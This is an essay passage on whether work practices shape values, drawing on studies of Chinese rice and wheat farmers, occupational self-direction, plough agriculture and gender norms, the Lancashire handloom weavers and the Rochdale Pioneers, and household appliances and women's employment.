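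The farmers did three tasks. In the first, they drew themselves and their family members as circles. Americans tend to draw themselves much larger than other people, and Japanese people do so less. Rice farmers enlarged themselves less than wheat farmers did (r = 0.18, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). In the second task, farmers imagined a business deal with a friend or a stranger who turned out to be honest or dishonest, and could pay to reward or punish that person. Rice farmers favoured the friend more (r = 0.18), and differed most from wheat farmers in punishing the dishonest stranger more harshly. In the third task, farmers saw 14 sets of pictures and chose which two things in each belonged together. Someone might pair a rabbit with a carrot, because rabbits eat carrots, or with a cat, because both are animals. Rice farmers more often paired things by how they relate,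 like the rabbit and the carrot, than wheat farmers did (r = 0.15).

When farmers drew their friends instead of their family, the two farms did not differ significantly (r = 0.07). Talhelm and Dong added the family version after testing had begun because some farmers had trouble thinking of friends to draw.

These effects are small. An r of 0.18 means that the farm a person lives on accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in their answers. But differences between whole countries on the same tasks are not very large either. The gap in favouring friends was about half the gap that earlier researchers found between students in Singapore and the United States.

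The results are also somewhat fragile. Talhelm and Dong did not register their analysis in advance, and they recruited through the farms' division leaders because they could not draw a random sample. The difference on the picture task is close to zero (r = 0.04) before adjusting for characteristics such as age and the mother's education. The study includes 234 people but only two farms, so anything else that set the farms apart for decades, such as an unusually strict founding leader, could have produced the same pattern.

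### Whether the tasks measure values

The three tasks probably don't all measure values. Pairing a rabbit with a carrot reflects a habit of thought rather than a value. The size of a circle might reflect modesty, or just how someone likes to draw. The business deal comes closest to measuring a value, because it measures what people say they would give up to reward a friend or punish a stranger, though the money was imaginary.

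Talhelm and Dong chose indirect tasks because surveys work poorly across cultures. Questionnaires often fail to find that East Asians are more collectivistic than Westerners, and in some data the answers contradict the indirect measures. Talhelm and Dong attribute this to flaws in the questionnaires, but the tasks could equally be measuring something other than what people consciously treat as important. The Ningxia study cannot settle this, because the farmers' answers to its one questionnaire about relationships were so unreliable that Talhelm and Dong discarded them.

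The study is decent evidence that growing up on a rice farm changes how people treat those close to them compared with outsiders, and weaker evidence about anything broader. Whether the change is an improvement depends on who is judging. Talhelm and Dong call the result of the business task "loyalty/nepotism" because the same answers could be called either, and a stranger would do better dealing with the wheat farmers. In a separate study a year later, the rice farmers also reported comparing themselves with other people more than the wheat farmers did.

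### A year without rice

Since 2000 the rice farm has been short of irrigation water, so each year about a third of its farmers take a turn at growing dryland crops such as wheat. When Talhelm and Dong ran their tests, 38 percent of the participants on the rice farm had grown no rice that year. The rotation applies to everyone, so these participants had not chosen to stop growing rice.

The farmers on rotation did not answer more like wheat farmers, as they should have if values depended on what a person had just been doing. The share of land a farmer had planted with rice that year predicted none of the results, while living on the rice farm still predicted all three differences.

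This rules out the idea that the values fade within a season of stopping the work, but it doesn't show what sustained them. The farmers on rotation had grown rice in most other years, so their past experience could have been enough. They also lived among rice farmers, and may have picked up the community's norms from neighbours rather than from farming. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study people who live in a rice-growing community but have never farmed.

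Chinese university students come close to that. Talhelm, in *Is Rice Farming Still Shaping The Way People Think?*, describes a study of about 1,400 students who moved across China for college. They did the picture task on arrival, after one semester, and three years later. Their answers shifted towards those of the locals, quickly at first and then more slowly, though none of the students was farming. The shift depended on whether people in the new place had historically farmed rice or wheat. Psychologists and psychology students had expected moving to a big city to make the students think much less like rice farmers, but moving to a big city or a wealthier area made no such difference.

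The students' case supports step 2, the claim that what a practice teaches spreads to people outside it. It also suggests that outsiders can still learn it after most local people have stopped farming. However, the students chose where to study, and the picture task is the one furthest from measuring a value.

### Jobs that leave room for judgement

Most people in rich countries no longer farm, but their jobs still differ greatly in how much they can decide for themselves. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler called this freedom occupational self-direction. A job has a lot of it if the work is complex enough to need thought and independent judgement, is not closely supervised, and is not routine. In *Occupational Experience and Psychological Functioning*, they argue that a job changes a man's values mainly because it "confronts him with demands he must try to meet". He comes to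 value in the rest of his life whatever helps him get on at work, whether that is initiative or obedience.

Their evidence began in 1964 with interviews of 3,101 men sampled from the American civilian workforce. In 1974 interviewers went back to 687 of them and also spoke to 555 of their wives. Schooler, Mulatu and Oates (2004), in *Occupational Self-Direction, Intellectual Functioning, and Self-Directed Orientation in Older Workers*, added a third round from 1994–95 and analysed the 244 men and women who were employed both then and in 1974.

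They measured something much closer to values than circles are. They combined people's views on authority, moral responsibility and how far they control their own lives into a single score for self-directed orientation. People said whether they agreed, for instance, that obedience to parents is the most important thing to teach children, and that any behaviour is acceptable as long as it doesn't get a person into trouble.

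The obvious difficulty is that people who value independence probably look for independent work. Schooler and colleagues therefore estimated both effects together. Leaving out background characteristics such as age and education, their model comes down to two equations:

- values in 1995 = a × values in 1974 + b × job in 1995 + other influences
- job in 1995 = c × job in 1974 + d × values in 1995 + other influences

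Here b is the effect of a person's job on their values, and d is the effect of their values on which job they have. The 1995 interviews alone could not separate the two, because a high b and a high d would both produce a correlation between jobs and values. The 1974 interviews help, provided that a person's job in 1974 has no direct effect on their values in 1995. If, among people with the same values in 1974, those with freer jobs tended to still have freer jobs in 1995 and had become more self-directed, that is evidence for b. The same reasoning, starting from differences in values in 1974, gives evidence for d.

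Freer work made people more self-directed, and self-directed people ended up in freer work. Both effects were statistically significant. Schooler and colleagues found no reliable difference between workers aged 57 or younger and older workers, which is evidence against the view that people's values are fixed early in life.

The method assumes that a job held in 1974 does not directly affect the person's values in 1995, which may not hold if values outlast the work that formed them. Schooler and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates mix the effects of present and past conditions. Their result is evidence that work shapes values at some point over twenty years, but it cannot show how quickly this happens or how long the effect lasts. The sample was also small for such a complex model, and they added some links to the model after seeing which ones would improve its fit.

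Later research mostly supports the two-way relationship. *Work made us what we are* (Fujihara, Kikkawa and Schooler, 2018) found the same pattern among older American and Japanese men. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Schooler was a co-author and the American men came from the original survey, but the Japanese data were separate.

Researchers disagree more about how much work matters compared with schooling. *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work* (Burger, Mele and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 19 American surveys between 1986 and 2016 in which schooling predicted what parents wanted to teach their children far better than occupation did. Kohn's own data had pointed the same way, but he usually combined education and occupation into one measure. If schooling does more than work to form these values, losing one kind of work matters less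 as long as schools continue to teach them.

Burger and colleagues also followed families in St. Paul, Minnesota, from 1988 to 2011. Parents with freer jobs cared more about intrinsic rewards, such as learning new things and making their own decisions (a standardised effect of 0.27). Their children, by their mid-twenties, cared somewhat more about the same things (0.15). Multiplying these gives 0.04, so the effect of a parent's job on the child's values was close to zero. Burger and colleagues measured the parents' jobs and values at the same time, so even the first figure depends on their assumption that the jobs came first.

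Occupational self-direction also differs from taking part in a slow practice. A manager may have plenty of self-direction after a year in the job, while an apprentice under a strict master has very little. This fits Dewey's concern about people who pursue aims that others have set for them. Machines could therefore shift values in either direction. A machine that makes the decisions and leaves people to feed it should make them more conformist, while one that takes over the routine work and leaves them the decisions should make them less so.

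### The plough

The values of American workers and Ningxia farmers might fade if their work disappeared for good. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) studies a case in which most of the people concerned no longer did the work. It tests Ester Boserup's (1970) hypothesis about why societies differ over whether women should work outside the home.

Work with hoes and digging sticks is easy to stop and start, so women could do it while looking after children. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, either to pull the plough or to control the animal that pulls it. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did. Boserup argued that in societies with ploughs men therefore took over the fields, women worked mostly at home, and people came to believe that women naturally belonged there.

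To test this, Alesina and colleagues matched records of 1,265 pre-industrial ethnic groups to the languages people speak today to estimate the share of each country's population whose ancestors used ploughs. In 2000, the share of women in the labour force was about 12 percentage points lower in countries where everyone had such ancestors than in otherwise similar countries where nobody did.

The plough might not be the cause, because societies that already kept women at home could have been quicker to adopt it. The relationship held after Alesina and colleagues adjusted for many other differences, including wealth, religion, warfare and communism. They also compared women living in the same districts of eight countries whose censuses recorded ethnicity. Those from plough-using groups were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Another survey recorded where people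 lived but not their ethnicity. Within countries, it showed almost no difference in women's employment between districts with more and less plough ancestry, though views about women's roles were still less equal in those with more.

The main evidence that the plough shaped these norms comes from differences between crops. Ploughs help farmers who grow wheat, barley and rye more than those who grow sorghum and millet, because the first group must prepare a large area in a short time. Soil and climate determine which of these crops a region can grow, and beliefs about women don't affect either. So if people whose ancestors lived on wheat land hold less equal norms today, it is hard to argue that the norms came first. This method gives an even larger estimate of the effect on women's participation, at about 22 points.

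The main criticism is that this works only if the type of crop affected gender norms solely through the plough. Alesina and colleagues say this can't be taken for granted. Their results held after they adjusted for slope, soil depth, temperature and rainfall, but their own figures still leave reason for doubt. Land suited to sorghum and millet hardly predicted whether people used the plough, yet women's participation today is about 19 points higher in countries whose people came from such land. Something about those places other than the plough seems to have mattered.

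The evidence that the norms outlasted the farming comes from the children of immigrants. Daughters of immigrants in the United States all face American laws and employers, but those whose parents came from plough-using societies were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Alesina and colleagues conclude that beliefs passed down in families may account for 35 to 50 percent of the full difference between countries, and laws, markets and institutions for the rest. In Europe, children of immigrants with plough-using ancestors were also 7 to 9 points more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. Agreement with that statement measures a value directly, which none of the Ningxia tasks does.

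Emigrants are not typical of the countries they leave, and many settle near one another, so some of the old customs may have moved with them. Cigno (2020), in *A Strictly Economic Explanation of Gender Norms*, argues instead that descendants of ancient farmers may benefit from marrying among themselves, which would keep the old division of labour going even in an industrial economy. On that account, people maintain the arrangement because they still benefit from it, and less of its persistence is due to inherited beliefs.

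Other researchers have reanalysed the data with mixed results. FORRT's *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2024 reanalysis by Baiardi and Naghi that used machine learning and found a larger effect on women's employment than the original study did. Vu's *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality* (2025) confirmed the relationship across countries. It also showed that plough ancestry does not predict whether men work, so plough ancestry is not just a marker of low employment overall. But the estimates for immigrants' children became much less precise once Vu allowed for some cultures holding on to their traditions more firmly than others.

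### How long the values last

Values formed by work can apparently outlast it, but for very different lengths of time. The Ningxia farmers kept theirs through at least one season away from rice. In Minnesota, only a little of the effect of parents' jobs on their values passed to their children. If Alesina and colleagues are right, beliefs that began with the plough have survived for generations after families stopped farming, even though norms about women's work changed quickly in many countries during the twentieth century.

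Part of the explanation is that other people and institutions keep passing on the values that the work formed. Vu found that in the folk tales of countries with more plough ancestry, men are more often violent and active than women, and less often dependent or busy at home. People can hear these tales without ever seeing a plough. Alesina and colleagues add that a society which believes women belong at home may write unequal rules on property or parental leave, which then reinforce the belief. A single family has neither a body of folk tales nor a legal system of its own, which may be why the effect in Minnesota was so weak. Similarly, the Ningxia farms had none of the family clans that developed in southern China, and the difference between the farms on the picture task was only 28 percent of the difference between northern and southern China.

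Stable surroundings may also help values last. Vu measured how much the climate varied from one generation to the next between 500 and 1900, and found that the plough's legacy was weaker among people whose ancestors had lived through more variation. The proposed reason is that tradition is a better guide when grandchildren face the same conditions as their grandparents. Vu also mentions the village of Peri on the island of Manus and the Polynesian community of Tikopia, where people abandoned old norms within a generation of European contact. If this explanation is right, the values that slow practices leave behind should fade faster when the rest of life is changing too, as it may be with AI.

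Together, the three bodies of research support step 1 better than the philosophers' examples could. People who did not choose their work came to differ in how they treat friends and strangers, and Americans became more or less self-directed depending on their jobs. The Ningxia research also bears on whether work can produce values that people did not inherit. Nearly all the farmers' parents came from wheat-growing provinces, so the rice farm's culture was probably new to most of the families who formed it, though it was old in southern China.

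None of this evidence is specifically about slowness or skill. Rice farmers' loyalty to friends and plough farmers' belief that women should stay at home were unintended by-products of what the work required, such as sharing water or controlling an ox. They were not the internal goods that MacIntyre describes. That weakens step 4, because other work with similar requirements should have similar effects, whether or not it takes years to learn. If rice farmers became loyal because irrigation made them depend on their neighbours, working on a fishing crew or in a volunteer fire brigade might have the same effect.

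The persistence of values also weakens step 4 in the short run, since families, schools and stories can keep a value alive for some time without the practice. But an inherited value may no longer fit the lives of those who hold it. The belief that women belonged at home may have suited farms where men controlled the plough, but it made much less sense once women could work in offices. People who no longer do the work also no longer face the problems that might have led them to revise what it taught.

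## The handloom weavers of Lancashire: a craft that died while its members built new institutions

Between the 1820s and 1850, the handloom weavers of Lancashire lost almost all their work to the power loom. In the same years, weavers and other threatened craftsmen helped to build Chartism, a mass movement for the vote. They also helped to create a kind of co-operative shop that people later copied around the world. The weavers may have reached new values because they were losing their work, whereas the descendants of plough farmers held on to old values after the work had ended.

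### Weaving before the power loom

William Radcliffe, in *On Power Looms* (1828), described the township near Manchester where he learned to weave. In 1770 only six or seven of its fifty or sixty farmers paid their rent from farming alone. The others, and all the cottagers, also spun or wove wool, linen or cotton. Men worked the looms, while women and boys carded the fibres and spun them by hand. It took six to eight people to supply one weaver with yarn, so there was work for nearly everyone aged seven to eighty. Radcliffe's mother taught him to card and spin when he was too small for the loom, and his father put him to weaving once he was strong enough.

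Machines replaced hand-spinning before hand-weaving. By 1788 families had put nearly all their spinning wheels into storage. Those who owned the new machinery earned three or four times as much as before, but hand-spinners lost the income that had supported them, and the district's spending on poor relief began to rise. Cheap yarn from these machines then created an enormous demand for weavers, and Radcliffe called the years from 1788 to 1803 the golden age of the trade. People knocked windows into old barns and cart-houses to make room for looms. Families brought home 40 to 120 shillings a week, whereas in 1770 a father had earned 8 to 10 shillings at his loom and each working son 6 to 8.

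Radcliffe remembered clean cottages, clocks in mahogany cases, silver or plated sugar-tongs and a church that was full every Sunday. His account is probably too rosy, since he had been an employer since the 1780s, was writing 25 years after the boom ended, and described only his own neighbourhood. He wrote almost entirely about what weavers could buy and said hardly anything about good cloth or pride in making it, the internal goods that a reader of MacIntyre would look for.

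In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson idealised the weavers in another way. He wanted to rescue them, along with other losers of the Industrial Revolution, from "the enormous condescension of posterity", and he thought historians still had to take sides between mutual help and competition as the basis of society. He judged that most working people lived badly in 1790 and still did in 1830, so he did not imagine a lost paradise. But he presented the typical worker as an heir to Bunyan, to remembered village rights and to craft traditions. That description fits the people who wrote pamphlets and organised protests but may fit their quieter neighbours less well.

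Thompson also noted that from about 1800 larger employers were replacing small masters and most weavers were becoming outworkers, who worked at home for wages and could lose the work at any time. Much of the independence they later defended had therefore gone before many power looms arrived.

### How the trade ended

There were few cotton handloom weavers in 1770, perhaps a quarter of a million in the 1820s and hardly any by 1850, according to a review in International Socialism of Duncan Bythell's book on the weavers. Thompson gives an estimate of 213,000 for the United Kingdom in 1833, when all the country's textile mills employed 191,671 adults. In east Lancashire, about 60,000 people, or 40 percent of the population, were handloom weavers in the mid-1820s, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*.

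The weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. According to the Open University account, a weaver could earn up to 23 shillings a week at the start of the century but only 5 to 8 shillings by 1826. The local history site Cottontown gives a much higher peak of 40 shillings in 1805, but it also reports that few weavers earned even 7 shillings by the 1820s. A factory worker minding four power looms in 1839 made about 17 shillings for a 69-hour week. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that cotton became one of the largest industries in Britain while its weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. They think this probably helped persuade the economist David Ricardo to give up his belief that machinery would benefit workers.

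The weavers tried strikes in 1808 and 1818, petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage and appealed directly to mill owners. A financial crisis in late 1825 caused a depression. Half to three quarters of the weavers in east Lancashire had too little work or none, and the price of bread and cheese doubled. Between 24 and 27 April 1826, crowds went from mill to mill destroying power looms. According to the Open University account, they meant to leave other property alone and hurt nobody, and they broke the looms to tell the government that people were starving. This sympathetic reading relies partly on a novel that Harriet Martineau published the following year. But the rising was more than a fit of rage at machines, since the weavers had already spent nearly twenty years seeking help by other means.

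Historians disagree about why the trade died out. Thompson argued that it ended as old weavers died, some early from poverty, and no young ones took their place. The Open University account supports him with parish records of many deaths among children and young adults from early 1826, but it doesn't compare them with an ordinary year. Bythell answered that the weavers were not particularly skilled and that mechanisation alone did not cause their hardship. The second point is hard to deny, because wages had been falling for decades before reliable power looms arrived in the mid-1820s. Besides machines, Thompson blamed war, taxes, the repeal of laws on wages and apprenticeship, and the power of employers. But if plain cotton weaving was easy to learn, newcomers would have pushed wages down even under kinder employers.

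Historians also disagree about when handloom weaving declined. Bythell has numbers falling fast in the 1830s, but later research has found handloom weavers still at work after Thompson thought they had disappeared. Timmins (1993), in *The Last Shift*, sets their decline within a larger argument that steam power had reached only a few industries by mid-century. An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, suggests two reasons why hand weaving lingered. In 1840 people still doubted that machines could ever make cloth that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion, so the weavers who made it still had a craft. Weavers of the cheapest cloth, who mostly had no better choice, worked for so little that employers could go on using them.

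Weaving plain cotton might not count as a slow practice if someone could learn it in a few months. Any values the weavers shared would then have come from something other than long training.

### Old communities and radical demands

In *The Radicalism of Tradition* (1983), the sociologist Craig Calhoun accepts that thousands of newcomers crowded into handloom weaving and degraded the craft. But he argues that this made little difference, because weavers still mostly lived, worked and rebelled in close communities. He sees tradition less as a matter of age than as tacit knowledge that people use and adjust in their daily dealings with one another, so a weaving village only thirty years old could still have a strong tradition.

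Such communities helped people protest in two ways. Members knew whom they could trust, so they could act together without first setting up a formal organisation, and they could hold out longer against repression. They also knew from experience a way of living that differed from factory work. Calhoun calls them reactionary radicals. They wanted to keep what they had, but by the early nineteenth century that would have required changing the direction of the whole economy. The journalist William Cobbett expressed their position in 1816: "We want great alteration, but we want nothing new."

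Calhoun's *Industrialization and Social Radicalism* traces this energy into Chartism. Workers had hoped the Reform Act of 1832 would make Parliament democratic, but it benefited only the middle class, and the New Poor Law of 1834 made poor relief much harsher. Factory workers, privileged artisans and ruined craftsmen united to demand votes for all men. Calhoun says handworkers were overrepresented among the movement's active members and leaders. But their numbers were shrinking, and they could not finish what they had begun. The Plug Plot riots of 1842 were the last large English riots to combine political demands with protest against industry. After that, factory workers increasingly turned to trade unions, which offered real gains at lower risk and did not require them to stop industrialisation.

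Bythell doubted that the weavers could have been Chartism's main support, since they lived in a few districts and were disappearing during the 1830s. His doubt is compatible with Calhoun's claim, because a group can supply more than its share of activists and still be a minority of the movement. To know how much the weavers contributed, historians would have to compare the occupations of local Chartist leaders with those of the people around them.

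It is harder to show that craft life, rather than politics, gave the movement its values. Thompson thought the political setting shaped workers' outlook as much as the steam engine did. Many had read Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man* or heard its arguments, and the government had responded to the French Revolution by suppressing their societies. He also stressed that shoemakers, saddlers, printers and builders were often at the centre of local movements. Not all of these trades competed with machines, so displacement cannot explain everything they wanted.

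Thompson does establish that many of the bitterest disputes were about independence, justice, secure work and the family's ability to earn its living together, as well as pay. Workers also developed new arguments. In 1817 the framework-knitters of Leicester, who made stockings on hand-operated frames, resolved that employers who cut wages to sell more abroad would lose two customers at home for every foreign one they gained. Their complaint about their own pay had grown into a theory of the national economy. Calhoun describes how some workers similarly stopped defending one trade against others and began to speak for all workers.

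These communities did not welcome everyone. The evidence is clearest in France, where artisans led the radical side in the uprising of June 1848. Workers from similar trades fought on both sides, and Calhoun reports that the clearest difference between them was age. Older craftsmen had protected their jobs with seniority rules, which strengthened their solidarity but shut out younger men, especially migrants. The young had little reason to care about the pride of a craft that excluded them, and many joined the force that put down the rising.

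### The shop in Rochdale

Co-operation left a more lasting institution than Chartism did. The best-known account of its origin is George Jacob Holyoake's *History of the Rochdale Equitable Pioneers*. Holyoake supported the movement and knew some of the founders. In his telling, "a few poor weavers out of employ" met at the end of 1843 to decide how to improve their lives. The flannel weavers of Rochdale had asked for higher wages. Some employers agreed to raise them if the rest did too, but others refused. The weavers went on strike one mill at a time, while those still at work paid twopence a week to support them. The strike failed, but some of the weavers kept paying the twopence, hoping to save enough to start manufacturing for themselves.

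They took the plan to a Sunday discussion, in the town's Temperance or Chartist Reading Room, about how best to improve the condition of the working class. In 1844 the Rochdale Society of Equitable Pioneers opened a shop with a few basic foods. By the late 1850s it was taking £76,000 a year.

Holyoake's account is not quite consistent. He describes starving weavers without work, but he also says they thought it a good time to ask for more money because the flannel trade was brisk. Flannel is a woollen cloth, so these were not the cotton weavers of the 1826 rising. Historians of co-operation have since found that many of the founders were skilled workers with some advantages and helpful connections, not poor weavers. A 1996 article in the magazine Rain describes them as artisans who were proud of their trades and wanted to avoid becoming factory labourers. Many had been Chartists or followers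 of Robert Owen, the reformer who planned self-governing industrial villages, and Methodism had taught them thrift and a dislike of church hierarchies.

The Pioneers combined several existing ideas in a shop that survived. In the eighteenth century, weavers in the Scottish village of Fenwick had formed a society that bought food in bulk and sold it to members, and an earlier co-operative shop in Rochdale had failed. Every member of the Pioneers had one vote, however many shares they owned. The shop sold pure food for cash, to keep its customers out of debt, and paid a fixed rate of interest on investments. It divided its profits among members in proportion to how much they had bought. From 1853, when Rochdale had no state schools, it also spent 2.5 percent of its profits on education.

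Equal treatment of women is the value that weaving households are least likely to have taught. Women could join the society with full voting rights, and Rain reports that the shop refused to let a husband withdraw his wife's savings, at a time when the law gave married women little control over property. But Owen's followers had already argued for women's equality, so the founders could have learned this value in the reading room rather than through weaving.

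In 1937 the International Co-operative Alliance adopted the Rochdale principles as standards for co-operatives everywhere. Of the values discussed so far, democratic control of a business is among the clearest to have reached people outside the trades involved, as step 2 requires. But the weavers had first wanted to be their own employers, and the shop organised people as customers instead. A member could vote on how to run the grocery and still have no say in the mill where he or she worked. Although the founders still valued independence, their most successful institution gave them more of it as customers than as producers.

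### Provoked by decline, or spent in it

Decline may have provoked the new values by forcing people whose trade no longer supported them to ask what they wanted and whom they could rely on, much as Dewey thought people reflect when something blocks a habit. If so, future displaced workers may respond as inventively. Alternatively, a last generation may have drawn on trust, pride and customs that the craft communities had built up and that nobody was replenishing. In that case, future workers will respond as inventively only if they still have such resources, and perhaps only once.

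American weavers are a problem for the first reading. *Labor and Laborers of the Loom*, a study of the years from 1780 to 1840, notes that displacement is prominent in histories of British weavers, but that American weavers in similar circumstances were silent. Losing a trade to machines was evidently not enough to start a movement. But the Americans may have had less to demand, since most white men in the United States could vote by 1840.

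France gives some support to the second reading. Factories spread more slowly there and most of the old crafts survived, so a French radical in 1848 could still call on working craft communities. Calhoun argues that these communities kept the movement going through two years of repression, and some seventeen departments rose against Louis-Napoleon's seizure of power in December 1851. By then, millions of people in Britain would sign a petition but very few would risk an uprising. But the comparison involves only two countries, and one had just overthrown its government. British workers could also hope for more from peaceful reform, which gave them a good reason not to revolt, whatever had happened to their communities.

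Comparing villages within Lancashire would be a better test. Some had had weavers for generations, while others filled with newcomers after 1788. If the movements drew on inherited bonds, the old weaving villages should have produced more Chartists and co-operators than the new ones, even where wages fell equally. If hardship provoked the new values, the villages where wages fell fastest should have produced the most, however long weaving had been established there. Membership lists that recorded people's occupations and birthplaces could help decide between these explanations.

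Factory towns are the other test, because the second reading implies they should have produced little of their own. Oldham changed especially fast. According to New Left Review's *John Foster's Class Struggle and the Industrial Revolution*, most of its workers wove on handlooms at home until the late 1820s, but most worked in factories by 1840. Foster saw intense class conflict in the town after this change, while a later study by Michael Winstanley emphasised agreement across the community.

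Evidence from later mill towns is more encouraging. Southern's *Cotton and the Community* (2016) describes factory communities in north-east Lancashire between about 1890 and the 1950s. They were full of chapels, clubs, unions, co-operatives and friendly societies, which insured members against sickness and death. In 1914 a newspaper noted that young women in Burnley's mills could run their own hockey clubs without help from charitable ladies. In 1930 workers in several towns were selling goods to one another inside the mills at less than shop prices, and owners found it hard to stop them because many workers thought they had a right to do it. Calhoun regards factory workers' politics as less radical than the weavers', but even he says they put great effort into respectability, through Sunday schools and the temperance movement, and these more moderate values count too.

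These towns count against step 4, since people there had found other ways to teach each other independence and mutual help, but they do not show that factory work created those values. Southern's towns lie in the part of Lancashire where two in five people had been handloom weavers in the 1820s, so the residents' grandparents may have passed on much of what he found. In an 1818 address, an anonymous cotton spinner in a Manchester factory complained that he could not take his skill to another town as a shoemaker or joiner could. This was decades before Ruskin and Morris made the loss of freedom in factory work a famous theme. Thompson, who reprinted the address, thought that factory workers had taken many of their ideas from domestic workers.

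The mills declined in turn after the First World War. Southern describes unions in north-east Lancashire losing strength and towns there trying to banish their image as cotton towns. This suggests that losing a trade does not reliably lead people to new values, since the mill workers had stronger unions and better schools than the handloom weavers ever had. But the mill workers also already had the vote, the co-operative shop and the right to join a union, so they had less need to invent institutions of their own.

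## Household machines and women's work: slow work whose end may have freed people to form new values

Unlike the weavers of Lancashire, American housewives who gave up the scrubboard and the coal stove lost no wages, and few of them wanted the work back. Over the twentieth century, about half of all married women came to have paid jobs, and most Americans came to approve of this. If household machines made this possible, the end of this slow work gave people new ways to form values instead of taking one away. This is the strongest historical case against the worry that losing slow practices weakens the sources of future values.

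### Seven tons of coal

In 1890 only about a quarter of American houses had running water, and none had central heating. Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005) report in *Engines of Liberation* that the average household carried 7 tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water around the home each year. On washday someone carried water to a wood or coal stove, heated it, rubbed the clothes on a board, rinsed them, wrung them out and hung them up. Ironing meant reheating heavy irons on the stove again and again, so the fire had to burn for much of the day, even in summer.

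An American agency for rural electrification timed 12 farm wives doing laundry in 1945 and 1946. One of them, Mrs. Verett, took about 4 hours to wash a 38-pound load by hand with the help of a petrol-driven machine, and another 4.5 hours to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron and a supply of hot water, she washed the same load in 41 minutes and ironed it in 1 hour 45 minutes. She also walked about 220 yards instead of well over a mile. The agency existed to promote electricity, and these figures describe only one woman. But washing with a scrubboard would probably have taken her even longer than the 4 hours recorded.

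### How much appliances could explain

About 5 percent of married American women worked for pay in 1900 and about 50 percent in 1980. Greenwood and colleagues built a mathematical model to estimate how much of this rise appliances could have caused. In the model, each couple decides whether to buy modern appliances and whether the wife takes a 40-hour job. Husbands always have jobs and never do housework. Appliances get about 8 percent cheaper every year, so rich couples buy them first.

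In the model, housework takes 58 hours a week with the old equipment and 18 with the new, based on estimates for 1900 and 1975. Out of about 112 waking hours a week, a wife with a 40-hour job would have 14 left over with the old equipment and 54 with the new.

In their model, Greenwood and colleagues then let appliance prices fall and women's pay rise from 48 to 59 percent of men's, roughly as both did historically. The share of wives with jobs eventually rises from zero to 51 percent. Cheaper appliances alone bring it to 28 percent, and better pay alone to only 10 percent. The other 13 points appear only when both changes happen together, because a higher wage attracts few women who already work 58 hours a week at home. In a second version of the model, where women can divide their time more freely, labour-saving goods account for about half of the rise.

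These results show only that appliances could have had a large effect. The model leaves out changes in schooling, law and social norms, though Greenwood and colleagues accept that norms may also have mattered. They have a good argument that pay alone doesn't explain why more wives took jobs, since women's pay hardly rose relative to men's between 1940 and 1980, when a great many did.

Employment could also lead to appliance ownership, because a wife with a wage can afford a washing machine. *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation* uses the 1960 and 1970 censuses to address this problem. It predicts a married woman's appliance ownership from that of single women in her state, whose employment did not rise in that decade. The results suggest that appliances helped bring wives into work during the 1960s. Something similar may have happened more recently in Peru,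 where *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation* (Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez, 2025) reports that labour force participation rose as imported appliances became cheaper.

### Where the saved time went

In *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan doubts that the machines saved much time. She cites a survey of time studies from 1920 to 1970 in which women without jobs did about 53 hours of housework a week throughout the period. The early studies were small and defined housework differently, but few of them suggest that machines gave women much leisure.

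Laundry took the average housewife 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964, according to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, Cowan's summary of the argument for general readers. Families were washing far more. Teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every weekend, and men gave up detachable collars, so the whole shirt had to be washed. By the 1980s a housewife washed about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had. Many families had also stopped paying other people to do the work. The number of household servants fell from one for every 11 American households in 1910 to one for every 17 in 1920, and the electric washer later put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business.

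In *More Work for Mother*, Cowan (1985) argues that household machines mainly replaced the work of men, children and servants. A gas range would have ended the father's and children's chores in Borgmann's wood stove example, but someone would still have had to cook dinner.

Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked old time diaries to modern surveys to estimate hours for the whole population. Working-age women spent about 6 fewer hours a week on home production in 1965 than in 1900, and about a further 12 fewer by 2005. Men spent 13 more hours a week in 2005 than in 1900. The average across the whole population rose slightly.

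These figures are a problem for *Engines of Liberation*, whose model relies on a fall of 40 hours, though the two don't measure quite the same thing, because home production also includes shopping and childcare. The timing also fits the model poorly. Two thirds of the fall in women's hours came after 1965, when most homes already had the main appliances and wives were taking jobs in large numbers. Some women probably did less housework because they had jobs, rather than the other way round.

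Still, average hours don't show how much time the machines could have saved. A family with a washing machine could stay as clean as before in much less time, or become much cleaner in the same time. For decades most families chose to be cleaner, but a woman who wanted or needed a job could choose to save time. Cowan reports that wives with full-time jobs got by on about 35 hours of housework a week. She credits household technology with "facilitating (as opposed to causing)" their employment, since removing the heaviest labour let women do two jobs without ruining their health. She also credits vaccines and antibiotics. Before these existed, a child with pneumonia might need six months in bed, usually nursed by the mother.

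### Clean sheets and guilt

The first new values to follow the machines concerned housework itself and had little to do with women's independence. Cowan read the better women's magazines of the 1920s and found that the meaning of housework had changed. Before the First World War, the magazines treated it as a trial to get through until the family could find a servant. After the war, they presented laundering as "an expression of love" and cleaning the bathroom sink as a way to protect the family from disease. Cowan sums up the magazines' mood as "guilt", which a mother was supposed to feel if her baby gained too little weight or her children went to school in scuffed shoes.

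Magazines are better evidence of what editors and advertisers urged on women than of what women believed. Cowan concedes in a footnote that the guilt may reflect new advertising techniques rather than new attitudes. But women did wash more and spend more time on their children, so they probably accepted at least some of the message. Some of the advice was good, since sterilised bottles and balanced meals protect children. However, the soap manufacturers who helped set the new standard of whiteness profited when women tried to meet it.

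### From 18 percent to 88 percent

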